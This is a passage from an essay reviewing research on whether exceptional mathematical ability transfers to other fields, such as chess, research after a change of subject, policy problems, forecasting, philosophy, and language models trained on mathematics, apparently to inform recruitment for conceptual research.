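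The gap was wider on the cognitive reflection test. In one of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. The players got 69 percent of the questions right and the students 25 percent, an effect size of 1.54, which is about three times the average gap that Sala and Gobet reported between players and non-players. The players were also about twice as likely to prefer a larger payment later to a smaller one now (49 percent of choices against 24). They took more of the clearly favourable gambles, but there was little evidence that the groups differed on unfavourable ones.

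These gaps are impressive, but the study is small, and Campitelli and colleagues didn't measure general intelligence. Psychology students may also be a weak comparison group for a test made of short mathematical puzzles. Motivation could explain part of the difference. In an earlier study, chess players spent far longer than other people planning their answers to the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, and their advantage was no longer significant when researchers limited the planning time. Those players were much weaker than the Argentine ones. Taking time to think is also arguably part of the skill, and an employer might value someone who habitually checks an attractive first answer.

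### The odds for an exceptional mathematician

A correlation between two skills that looks modest can make someone who is extremely good at one much more likely to be extremely good at the other. In the general population, about one person in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above average at a skill such as conceptual research. The odds could be much higher for a mathematician who is 4 standard deviations above average in mathematical ability, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches.

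The simplest way to calculate this is to assume a bivariate normal distribution. Each skill follows the usual bell curve, and a single number, the correlation *r*, describes how the two go together. If we measure both skills in standard deviations from the average, then

second skill = *r* × mathematics + remainder

The remainder is the part of the second skill unrelated to mathematics. It has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

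Suppose that *r* is 0.5. The mathematician's expected level in the second skill is 0.5 × 4, or 2, and the remainder has a standard deviation of √0.75, or 0.87. To pass 3, the mathematician needs a remainder above 1, or 1.15 standard deviations, which about 12 percent of people have. A random person has a 0.13 percent chance of passing 3. The mathematician is therefore about 90 times as likely as a random person to be excellent at the second skill, but still has about a seven in eight chance of falling short.

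| Correlation between the skills | Mathematician's expected level | Standard deviation of the remainder | Chance of passing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 3 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 12 percent |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 39 percent |

The chance is 13 times as high with a correlation of 0.7 as with 0.3. People who disagree about whether to recruit mathematicians for unusual work may be disagreeing about the size of this correlation, and nobody has a good test for measuring it in conceptual research.

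General ability alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5 between mathematics and the second skill. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with general ability and they share nothing else, the correlation between them is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A mathematician who is 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics would then have an expected general ability 2.8 standard deviations above average, because some of what makes a great mathematician is specific to mathematics. Under this assumption, an employer who knew each applicant's general ability exactly would learn nothing more about the second skill from their mathematics. In practice, ordinary intelligence tests contain few questions hard enough to distinguish between people at this level, so mathematical achievements may still provide information that test scores don't.

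Even a good source of recruits can contain only a small share of the people an employer wants. Among 100 million adults, about 3,200 would be at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, and about 135,000 would be more than 3 above it in the second skill. If the two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only about 500 people would be in both groups. An employer who recruited only from the top mathematicians would therefore miss more than 99 percent of the people who are excellent at the second skill.

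The calculation assumes that the relationship between the two skills is the same at every level of ability. This is a guess, because researchers have tested very few people 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the second skill levels off among the very able, the odds are worse than those in the table. The calculation also leaves out motivation, and someone with the ability to do good work in another field may not want to.

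### Why the link looks weaker among experts

The same model helps explain why intelligence predicts so little among strong chess players. A correlation depends partly on how much people in the group differ, and it weakens when they differ little, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. People in the whole population differ enormously in mathematical ability, so its influence on a second skill is easy to see. Among top mathematicians, that influence is harder to see because they differ little in mathematical ability, while everything else that affects the second skill still varies as much as it does in the whole population.

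One can calculate how much the correlation shrinks. Let *u* be the standard deviation of mathematical ability within the group, divided by its standard deviation in the population. The correlation within the group is then

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

For the top 1 percent in mathematics, *u* is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.18. For people at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, *u* is about 0.22 and the correlation falls to 0.12. An extra standard deviation of mathematical ability still adds half a standard deviation to the second skill, as it does for everyone else, but two people in such a group seldom differ by a whole standard deviation in mathematical ability.

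A survey of professional mathematicians could therefore find that the best of them are hardly any better at the second skill than the others, even though all of them are far better at it than the average person. This would give an employer good reason to prefer a top mathematician to someone chosen at random, but not to pay much more for the most brilliant mathematician.

Restriction of range explains only part of the pattern in chess. The ranked players' ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system, so *u*, the ratio of the two, is 0.74. That would lower a correlation of 0.32, the figure for unranked players, to 0.24. Burgoyne and colleagues found 0.14 among ranked players. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.25, or to differences in age and in the measure of chess skill. The restriction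 may also be more severe than these figures suggest, because most casual players never get a rating.

Selection for success can even make a correlation negative. If a youth squad accepts any child whose points for talent and practice add up to at least 10, a child with 8 points for talent needs only 2 for practice, while a child with 3 for talent needs 7. Within the squad, the less talented children will tend to practise most, so they may play as well as the others or better. Something like this may explain the correlation of −0.51 in the elite group of young players. It wouldn't mean that talent is a handicap in chess, because an untalented child who didn't practise would not have made the squad.

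### Children with exceptional test scores

Differences near the top can still matter over a whole career. The best-known evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley gave bright 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admission test. They would all have got nearly everything right on an ordinary school test, but their SAT scores were widely spread.

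*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people who had scored in the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. By about the age of 50, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, many times the share in the general population. The whole group had 681 patents and had published 7,572 refereed articles. Success wasn't confined to mathematical careers, since another 2.3 percent were top executives at large or well-known companies and 2.4 percent were lawyers at major firms or organisations.

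The study didn't measure what caused this success. Many of these children must have had educated parents and good schools, and being told at 13 that you are exceptional might change what you aim for. Most of the children never became professors or chief executives.

The balance between mathematical and verbal ability was also informative. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, used data on 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1 percent by age 13 and whom researchers had tracked for more than 25 years. Each person's level was the sum of their mathematical and verbal SAT scores, and their tilt was the mathematical score minus the verbal one. A child with 650 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has the same level as a child with the scores reversed, but their tilts are +200 and −200.

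Level helped predict how much people achieved creatively, even within the top 1 percent. Tilt predicted the field in which they achieved it. People who had been relatively better at mathematics were more likely to get patents or academic posts in science and engineering, while those relatively better at the verbal part were more likely to publish novels or get posts in the humanities.

Tilt may work partly through interest, since a child who finds mathematics easier than reading will probably enjoy it more and choose it more often. The result therefore doesn't show that the scientists would have been bad at writing novels. Still, an employer whose work depends on careful writing should probably look at verbal ability too, because anyone chosen purely for extreme mathematical ability is likely to have a mathematical tilt. If mathematical and verbal ability have a correlation of 0.7, someone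 4 standard deviations above the mean in mathematical ability will on average be only 2.8 above it in verbal ability. That's still very high, but many people with less mathematical ability will be better verbally.

### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is even more selective. Each country sends up to six high-school students, who try to solve six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, using records of doctorates, publications, citations and prizes in mathematics.

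Participants scored an average of 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule found that, after adjusting for country and year, each extra point went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted more than points on the easier ones. Even among these exceptional teenagers, ten more points went with a noticeably better chance of a research career, although only 22 percent of all participants got a doctorate in mathematics.

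The differences were largest for the greatest achievements. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten top-ranked departments, even though people with those doctorates have already come through a demanding selection. The figure of 50 is imprecise because only about 0.2 percent of the participants, or around nine people, won a Fields Medal.

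The result also shows that skill at well-defined problems can predict success at less well-defined ones, at least within mathematics. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants have only a few hours to solve them, without books or colleagues. A research mathematician may spend years on a question that might have no answer, and has to come up with questions and concepts as well as proofs. Agarwal and Gaule point out these differences and say they make the link less obvious than it seems. But both activities are mathematics, and someone who trains for the olympiad learns things that are useful in research.

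A high score might also lead to later success by giving a teenager confidence or a place at a better university. In their *Online Appendix*, Agarwal and Gaule say they can't directly test whether the score itself has an effect. The question matters little to an employer, but a lot to a government that wants more great mathematicians.

Mathematical careers depend on opportunity as well as talent. Olympiad participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer mathematical publications than participants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. Their universities were often worse, and some may have preferred a career that paid sooner. Someone with few publications may therefore still be very talented, and an employer could find such people by looking at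 old olympiad results.

*Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, extends the argument to olympiads in other sciences, whose medallists number only about 1,000 a year, and concludes that these contests are a powerful signal of scientific talent. But the mathematical records can't show how well a medallist does in a different field, because a gold medallist who became a brilliant biologist would appear in them as someone with few mathematical publications.

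### When successful researchers change subject

Fields medallists provide a more direct test, because many of them start working on unfamiliar topics after they win. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, who had won other major prizes and whose early work was often cited. The contenders are a good comparison group because luck plays a part in who gets the medal. The committee awards it every four years, to at most four people, none of them over 40. Oded Schramm missed the age cutoff by three weeks, and *The New York Times* considered it almost certain that he would otherwise have won.

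Between the ages of 20 and 39, the medallists and the contenders published at the same rate, about 3.4 papers a year. After 40, the medallists published 1.2 fewer papers a year than the contenders. After adjusting for age, calendar year and individual differences, Borjas and Doran estimated that winning the medal reduced output by about 24 percent. The medallists' papers also received fewer citations, and their chance of having a paper in the top 0.5 percent for citations fell by 15.6 percentage points relative to the contenders'.

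To find out what the medallists were doing instead, Borjas and Doran used a classification of mathematical papers into 73 fields. They took the two fields in which each mathematician had published most before the medal, plus up to 15 closely related fields for each, and counted any paper outside these fields as a move into unfamiliar work. Before the medal year, such moves made up about 5 percent of papers in each group. Afterwards the share rose to 10 percent for the contenders and 25 percent for the medallists.

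Papers in unfamiliar fields took about 0.2 years longer to produce, or roughly ten weeks. That is a big delay for people who had been publishing a paper every three months. Borjas and Doran used it to estimate how much of the fall in output came from changing subject:

1. Winning the medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points.
2. At four papers a year, this means 0.6 more unfamiliar papers a year (0.15 × 4).
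3. Each takes 0.2 years longer, so together they use up 0.12 years, or 12 percent of the medallist's time.
4. Output fell by 24 percent, so the moves explain about half of the fall.

The calculation is rough, but the design is well suited to the question of transfer because it compares each mathematician's output before and after the medal. Winning a prize does not change anyone's general ability, so the extra ten weeks must reflect something other than a lack of talent. The most likely explanation is that a mathematician in a new field has to learn its methods and has less idea of what will work. If so, changing fields slows some of the world's most brilliant people by a real but fairly modest amount.

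Changed motives probably explain much of the rest. A medallist has job offers and invitations, no longer needs to impress a prize committee, and is free to take more holidays or choose risky and enjoyable topics. A paper may also take longer because its author is in less of a hurry. The citation data also cover only a limited number of journals, including the main mathematical ones, so a paper that impressed biologists could look like a failure.

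Some of the moves were very successful. Stephen Smale won the medal after solving a famous problem in the geometry of many-dimensional spaces. He later worked on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which physics students study early in their training, and his work helped build the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. René Thom and David Mumford also moved to distant subjects after their medals, Thom to catastrophe theory and Mumford to the mathematics of vision. But Borjas and Doran chose these three because they were well known, and each of them brought mathematics to his new subject rather than having to excel at something unmathematical.

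In *The pivot penalty in research*, Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary researchers using millions of papers and patents. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. Papers further from the author's earlier work had less impact. About 7 percent of the closest papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of the most distant ones.

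Researchers whose work is going badly may be the most likely to change direction, which would create a penalty even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore studied people who moved because of unexpected events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, and found a penalty there too, so struggling researchers are less likely to explain the whole effect. The finding doesn't show how much of the penalty comes from not knowing the new field and how much comes from other disadvantages, such as having no reputation or contacts there.

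*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data but suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields, and said the paper neglected the benefits of moving. One such benefit may come late, since a researcher's first paper in a new field could do badly and still prepare the way for an excellent fifth one. An average over single papers would mostly reflect the early setbacks.

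### Problems that outsiders solved

Outsiders do better in some circumstances. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that the laboratories of 26 firms had failed to solve. The firms posted them through InnoCentive, a company that offered a network of up to 80,000 scientists prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 expressed interest. Reviewers judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

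Among the people who submitted solutions, those who rated the problem as further from their own field of expertise were more likely to win. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani think both results occur because people on the edge of a field, technically or socially, bring different ways of looking at a problem. In their geometric example, a circle is easier to describe by angle and distance from the centre than by horizontal and vertical coordinates, while the opposite is true of a rectangle. In one industrial case, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a firm had thought was a chemistry problem.

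This result need not contradict the pivot penalty, because the firms' own specialists had already tried to solve these problems and failed. The usual methods of the field therefore probably didn't work on them. A physicist would have no such advantage on a typical chemistry problem, which chemists solve without asking for help. Fixation may also have hindered the specialists, as it did the chess players who kept looking at a familiar solution.

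The outsiders also chose their problems, so a physicist could ignore a hundred postings and answer the one that resembled a physics problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani used a two-stage statistical model to account for people's choice to take part, but the typical physicist still can't expect to do as well on a chemistry problem that an employer has picked. The results are better evidence for showing a problem to many kinds of people than for hiring one outsider to work on whatever comes up.

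Finally, the firms had stated clearly what would count as a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani compare the contests to the British government's prize of up to £20,000, announced in 1714, for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, found it by building a better clock. Harrison didn't need to persuade astronomers that clocks were a respectable approach, because the law specified how accurate a method had to be. In a field without such a test, an outsider has to learn what insiders would accept as an answer, or convince them to accept something else.

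## How experts do on ill-defined problems outside their field

Conceptual alignment research usually has no agreed test of a good answer, and most government policy questions don't have one either. Psychologists have given policy questions and research problems to experts in other fields. These studies are the closest human evidence on how a mathematician might do at conceptual work.

### Chemists on Soviet farming

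In 1983 the psychologists Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine running the Soviet ministry of agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would increase production. The participants were political scientists specialising in the Soviet Union, political scientists specialising in other areas such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) summarises how the groups' answers differed.

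| Group | Time spent working out the problem | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet specialists | A lot | Few, abstract | Long |
| Other political scientists | A lot | Few, abstract | Short |
| Chemists | Little | Many, concrete | Short |
| Students | Little | Many, concrete | Short |

In *Das Lösen schlecht strukturierter Probleme*, Voss (1990) describes the specialists' approach in more detail. They reviewed the problem's history, including why earlier remedies had failed, and looked for its main causes. One solution was to invest more capital, which would improve transport, increase storage and provide spare parts for tractors. The specialists explained how their plans would work, thought of objections and answered them. Students tended to list separate remedies such as crop rotation, which the specialists saw as details that a broader solution would take care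 of.

The chemists had doctorates and years of research experience, but they still answered like the students. Voss attributed this to a lack of knowledge or to unfamiliarity with the methods of political science. These explanations are hard to distinguish, because a chemist may know to ask why earlier remedies failed but can't do so without knowing what they were. The chemists also had to answer on the spot without looking anything up, a kind of test that Bransford and Schwartz compare to sequestering a jury. A month of reading might have helped the chemists more than it would have helped the students, but the study didn't test this.

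The comparison also favours insiders. The researchers compared the form of people's answers because nobody could check whether more capital would have improved Soviet harvests. Voss points out that nobody can prove a solution to an ill-defined problem correct, and that a solution counts as good if experts in the field accept it. By these standards, a chemist with an excellent but unorthodox idea and a short argument for it would look like a beginner.

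In another study, Voss and colleagues asked people about car prices, inflation and the government deficit. Some had taken one or two economics courses and some had taken none. Those who had been to college gave better answers than those who hadn't, but the economics courses made no difference. College may have taught people to draw sound conclusions from what they knew, or colleges may have admitted people who already could. This advantage couldn't have shown up in the Soviet study, because everyone in it had at least started college.

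An outsider who gives weaker answers alone may still be useful in a group. In an analysis Voss describes, American officials all saw the problem the same way at the start of the Korean War, and nobody proposed alternatives. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials saw the problem in several ways and suggested several solutions. These cases fit the idea that a group whose members all have the same training may overlook some options, though two cases can't establish a rule.

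### Designing experiments in another speciality

The chemists faced an unfamiliar kind of question as well as an unfamiliar subject. Scientists do much better when only the subject is unfamiliar.

Schraagen (1993), in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and another cola. The participants were psychologists who studied the senses, psychologists from other specialities, graduate students and undergraduates. Both groups of established psychologists made sure they understood the problem, chose a general type of experiment and then systematically filled in the details, running through the study in their heads. However, specialists in the senses rated the designs by psychologists from other specialities as much worse. These designs were logical, but many would have failed for practical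 reasons. Schraagen concluded that experts keep the form of their reasoning on an unfamiliar problem, but that its content is worse.

Schunn and Anderson wanted a more complete list of the skills experts keep when they work outside their field. They recruited four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who had done little or no work on it, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of psychologists had similar numbers of publications and years of experience.

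The task was to explain why people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions, which is called the spacing effect. One theory was that people associate a memory with their surroundings and mood at the time. If they spaced their sessions, they would associate it with more varied conditions, at least one of which is likely to resemble those of the test. The other theory was that the mind uses the gaps between sessions to estimate how long it will need the memory. Participants could vary six things, including the gap between sessions, the delay before the test and the type of test. A computer then gave them made-up but realistic results, which contradicted the first theory.

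The table shows the percentage of each group who did certain things. It divides the undergraduates by SAT math score.

| What people did | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100 | 100 | 64 | 6 |
| Judged at least one theory by opinion alone, ignoring their results | 0 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
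| Ran an experiment where everyone remembered almost everything or almost nothing | 0 | 17 | 14 | 25 |

The first two rows involve general skills, which both groups of psychologists had. Both groups also chose sensible values for the variables, kept other conditions the same across experiments, and ignored small random differences in the results. They were equally good at noticing when the effect of one variable depended on another. The psychologists from outside the field kept their experiments simple, as a newcomer should.

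Other skills required knowledge of memory research. The specialists knew that results often depend on the type of test, so they were more likely to vary it. They also knew to choose gaps between sessions similar in length to the delay before the test, because one of the theories made an important prediction there. They could avoid tests that were far too easy or too hard, as the last row of the table shows, although the 17 percent there is one person out of six. All four specialists worked out that the first theory was wrong, and far fewer of the others did. The specialists also needed fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 versus 4.8 for the other psychologists.

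Schunn and Anderson think that chess gives a misleading picture of expertise in science. Chess players can rely on recognising familiar patterns, but a scientific discovery is by definition new, so recognition helps less and general methods matter more. If they are right, a researcher should lose less than a chess master by moving to another field. Their experiment supports this only for designing and interpreting experiments. They acknowledge that it didn't test whether people could come up with research questions or propose theories, which make up much of conceptual research.

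They also argue that general reasoning ability can't explain the psychologists' advantage. The two groups of students had average maths scores of 728 and 586 but almost the same verbal scores. The difference in their general skills overall was small and not significant, but it was very large for the most basic skill, connecting the experiment to the theories. About nine of the 14 students with higher maths scores mentioned the theories while designing experiments, compared with one of the 16 others. Mathematical ability may therefore help people understand the purpose of an unfamiliar research task, even if it doesn't teach them to experiment well. But the higher scorers were also more likely to be studying computing, engineering or mathematics, so their courses might have helped.

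Since all ten experts were psychologists, their fields may have been too similar for a good test of transfer. In *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, Harrison and Schunn (2004) compared less similar fields. They gave two tasks to 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology and 33 undergraduates. One task was to find out how six properties of water, such as its temperature, affect a bacterium that gives fish open sores. The other was to find out how the characteristics of managers affect the objectivity of their staff appraisals.

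The graduate students did about as well in the other field as in their own, and better than the undergraduates in both. For example, it was best to change only one variable at a time, and the graduate students changed an average of 1.23 while the undergraduates changed 1.42. In their own field, 46 percent of the graduate students used their notes to keep track of hypotheses, and 36 percent did so in the other field, compared with 20 percent of undergraduates. The study had so few participants that it could have missed the graduate students doing modestly worse outside their field. The graduate students had higher scores on college and graduate admission tests, but those scores didn't predict how well people did at the tasks.

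Although the two tasks were about different subjects, they had the same structure. Each had six variables and one outcome to measure, so a biologist could use the same method on managers as on bacteria. Lehman and colleagues found the same pattern among graduate students, who could apply the rules they practised to new subjects. A mathematician who moves into conceptual research would have a similar advantage in checking whether an argument is valid or constructing a counterexample. The experiments give no reason to expect the same advantage in deciding which question to ask, because the researchers had already chosen the questions for the participants.

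### Do scores on well-defined problems predict skill at ill-defined ones?

In *Cognitive Processes in Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problem-Solving*, Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995) compared people's performance on well-defined problems, which each had a single, guaranteed solution, and ill-defined problems, which had several possible solutions, none guaranteed. The results supported their prediction that performance on one kind would be unrelated to performance on the other, and they concluded that the two kinds require separate mental processes. If so, even a brilliant record in mathematics might be little evidence of ability in conceptual work.

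People's beliefs about knowledge, such as whether it is certain and how people acquire it, predicted their answers to ill-defined problems but were unrelated to their performance on well-defined ones. King and Kitchener, who spent 25 years studying how hundreds of people reason about controversial questions, also found that such beliefs are related to how people make and justify their judgments. Someone who thinks that every question has a right answer that an authority knows may look for that authority instead of weighing the evidence.

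The finding that the two kinds of performance are unrelated is weaker than it seems, because random error in the measures can hide a real correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, and luck accounts for 40 percent of the variation in scores on a short set of puzzles and 60 percent of the variation in marks for a single essay. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.2 (0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.4)). In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so researchers would miss this correlation about half the time. If all participants are students at one university, the narrower range of ability will shrink the observed correlation further.

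The link with beliefs about knowledge shows that the scores for ill-defined problems weren't just noise. But people reported their own beliefs, and if the graders gave credit for acknowledging uncertainty, people who consider knowledge uncertain would have scored well for that reason alone.

Other research suggests that well-defined and ill-defined problems require overlapping abilities. Hong (1998), in *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, found that knowledge of the subject and skill at justifying an answer mattered for both. Solving ill-defined problems also required metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and depended on factors other than thinking skills. A mathematician could therefore have some of what an ill-defined problem requires but lack the rest.

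The best evidence for a link with general ability comes from research on complex problem solving, in which people try to control a simulated system. In one well-known simulation, by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, people act as mayor of a small town with a watch factory, a bank and schools. They can change taxes, housing and production, and the computer tracks results such as employment and residents' satisfaction. According to Voss, people typically expect linear growth when growth is exponential, and they overlook side effects. The least successful mayors jumped from topic to topic, or found one topic they could handle and ignored the rest.

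*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) pooled almost four decades of these studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and success at controlling these systems. Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence should therefore be nearly one standard deviation above average at these tasks. The correlation between intelligence and chess skill is much weaker.

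However, these simulations are complex without being very ill-defined. The mayor must manage many interacting variables but already knows the goals and the permitted moves, so Voss considers these problems fairly well structured. A real mayor might have to decide whether economic growth is worth the loss of a park, or whether a satisfaction survey measures anything important. Duncker's tumour problem is the opposite, since it involves only a doctor, a patient and some rays but allows many kinds of solution. The correlation of 0.43 shows that intelligent people are better at handling complicated systems, but not how much intelligence helps when the goal is unclear.

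Real-world experience also helps in simulations, but the benefit is limited. In a study by Reither, people tried to improve the lives of 300 poor nomads in a fictional African country over 20 simulated years. Participants who had lived in a developing country for six to eight years considered more factors than postgraduates who were about to go to one, and they increased the population more. But in both groups the population fell again during the last five years.

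### Political forecasting

Political forecasting has no fixed method, like a conceptual problem, but its answers can eventually be checked, like a sudoku's. Everyone can see in time whether a government fell, so researchers can score experts' predictions, which Voss and his colleagues couldn't do with plans for Soviet farms.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them to estimate the probabilities of events inside and outside their speciality. The specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from past trends.

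The outsiders did as well as the insiders, which could mean that their expertise transferred very well. It could also mean that, beyond a basic level, knowing more about a country did little to help anybody predict its future. The result also casts doubt on the measures in the Soviet study, where the specialists gave the longest arguments, because a long argument that answers every objection can still lead to a wrong prediction.

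How people thought mattered more for the accuracy of their forecasts than what they specialised in. Tetlock called people "hedgehogs" if they explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes" if they combined many ideas and readily admitted doubt. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly with long-range forecasts in their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to defend their favourite theory against any evidence. A mathematician who expects a single formal framework to explain a new field could make the same mistake.

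Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others later ran a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies. Each forecast received a Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent and is right four times out of five will average 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent.

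In 2015 Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so success wasn't just luck. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.23 with scores on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that measure fluid reasoning. The correlation was about 0.2 for political knowledge and 0.1 for open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. The best forecasters also regarded forecasting as a skill that requires deliberate practice.

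The participants were more intelligent than the general public, and their narrower range of ability probably weakened the link between puzzle scores and forecasting accuracy. How often people updated their forecasts was a much better predictor of accuracy, at 0.49. Effort explains part of that, but so does timing, because someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline has more information than someone who made one months earlier and never updated it.

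The tournament also provides rare evidence that training helps with open-ended problems. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams, and both made people more accurate. The training covered rules that apply directly to forecasting, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, so the benefit is closer to graduate students applying rules they have practised than to transfer from chess lessons to arithmetic.

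Forecasters find out whether they were right, often within months, but people who work on concepts usually don't, so they have less opportunity to learn which of their habits cause mistakes. Employers can't score a new definition of a concept the way a Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy, so they must rely on other researchers' opinions of it. Those opinions are more useful if training makes people's judgments about concepts reliable.

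### Are trained philosophers' judgments more reliable?

Philosophers have more training in conceptual problems than almost anyone, and studying philosophy may well improve scores on tests of reading and argument. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether this training also keeps the order in which people read about several cases from affecting their judgments, since the order should make no difference.

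Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just read the version with pushing.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people saw moral cases influenced the judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to an end. So at least some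 of the philosophers were adjusting the principle to fit judgments that the order had already influenced, rather than using a settled principle to judge the cases.

Some of this may come from wanting to be consistent. A philosopher who has just condemned pushing might notice that turning the trolley also kills one to save five, and condemn that too. That reasoning is consistent, but the conclusion would still depend on which case came first.

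Philosophers don't usually publish their first reactions, and they might correct such errors over months of writing and discussion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman partly tested this in 2015 by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who considered themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible as the rest. A short delay is much less than a year of criticism from colleagues, so we can't infer much from these experiments about the quality of finished philosophical work. But they are good evidence that having the right training isn't enough reason to trust someone's quick verdict on a hard case.

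Disagreements between trained researchers can also reflect differences in how they think. *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* reports a survey of 7,973 psychology researchers. Their positions on open questions were related to their cognitive traits as well as to the topics they studied, and these associations were also detectable in their publication records. The survey can't show that the traits caused the positions. But if people who think differently tend to favour different answers, an employer who recruits only one type of thinker for conceptual work may get agreement whether or not the answer is right.

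## What training language models on mathematics shows

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns by predicting text. Researchers can make two identical copies of a model, train only one on mathematics, and then test both on other things. Because the copies started out identical, any difference beyond chance must come from the training. Researchers can't make this comparison with students, because they can't copy a student.

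### Two ways to train a model on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this experiment with the model Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions, here 16 per problem, and training makes it more likely to produce solutions like those with the right final answer.

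Every copy took 12 tests. Four were in mathematics and four in other kinds of reasoning, such as science, programming and planning. The last four, which included following instructions and answering questions about a passage, needed little reasoning. The table shows the average percentage scores.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
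| SFT on long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT on solutions without long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL improved all three averages, while both kinds of SFT badly damaged performance on the tasks that needed little reasoning.

To compare models that start at different levels, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. They express the gain on each test as a percentage of the original score, average these gains within each group of tests, and calculate

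transferability index = 100 × average gain on other tasks / average gain in mathematics

For example, the RL copy gained 328, 309, 45 and 21 percent on the four mathematics tests, an average of 176. It gained 182, 9, 1 and 14 percent on the tests that needed little reasoning, an average of 52. The second average is about 29 percent of the first, so the index is about 29. For SFT on long solutions, the index was −41.

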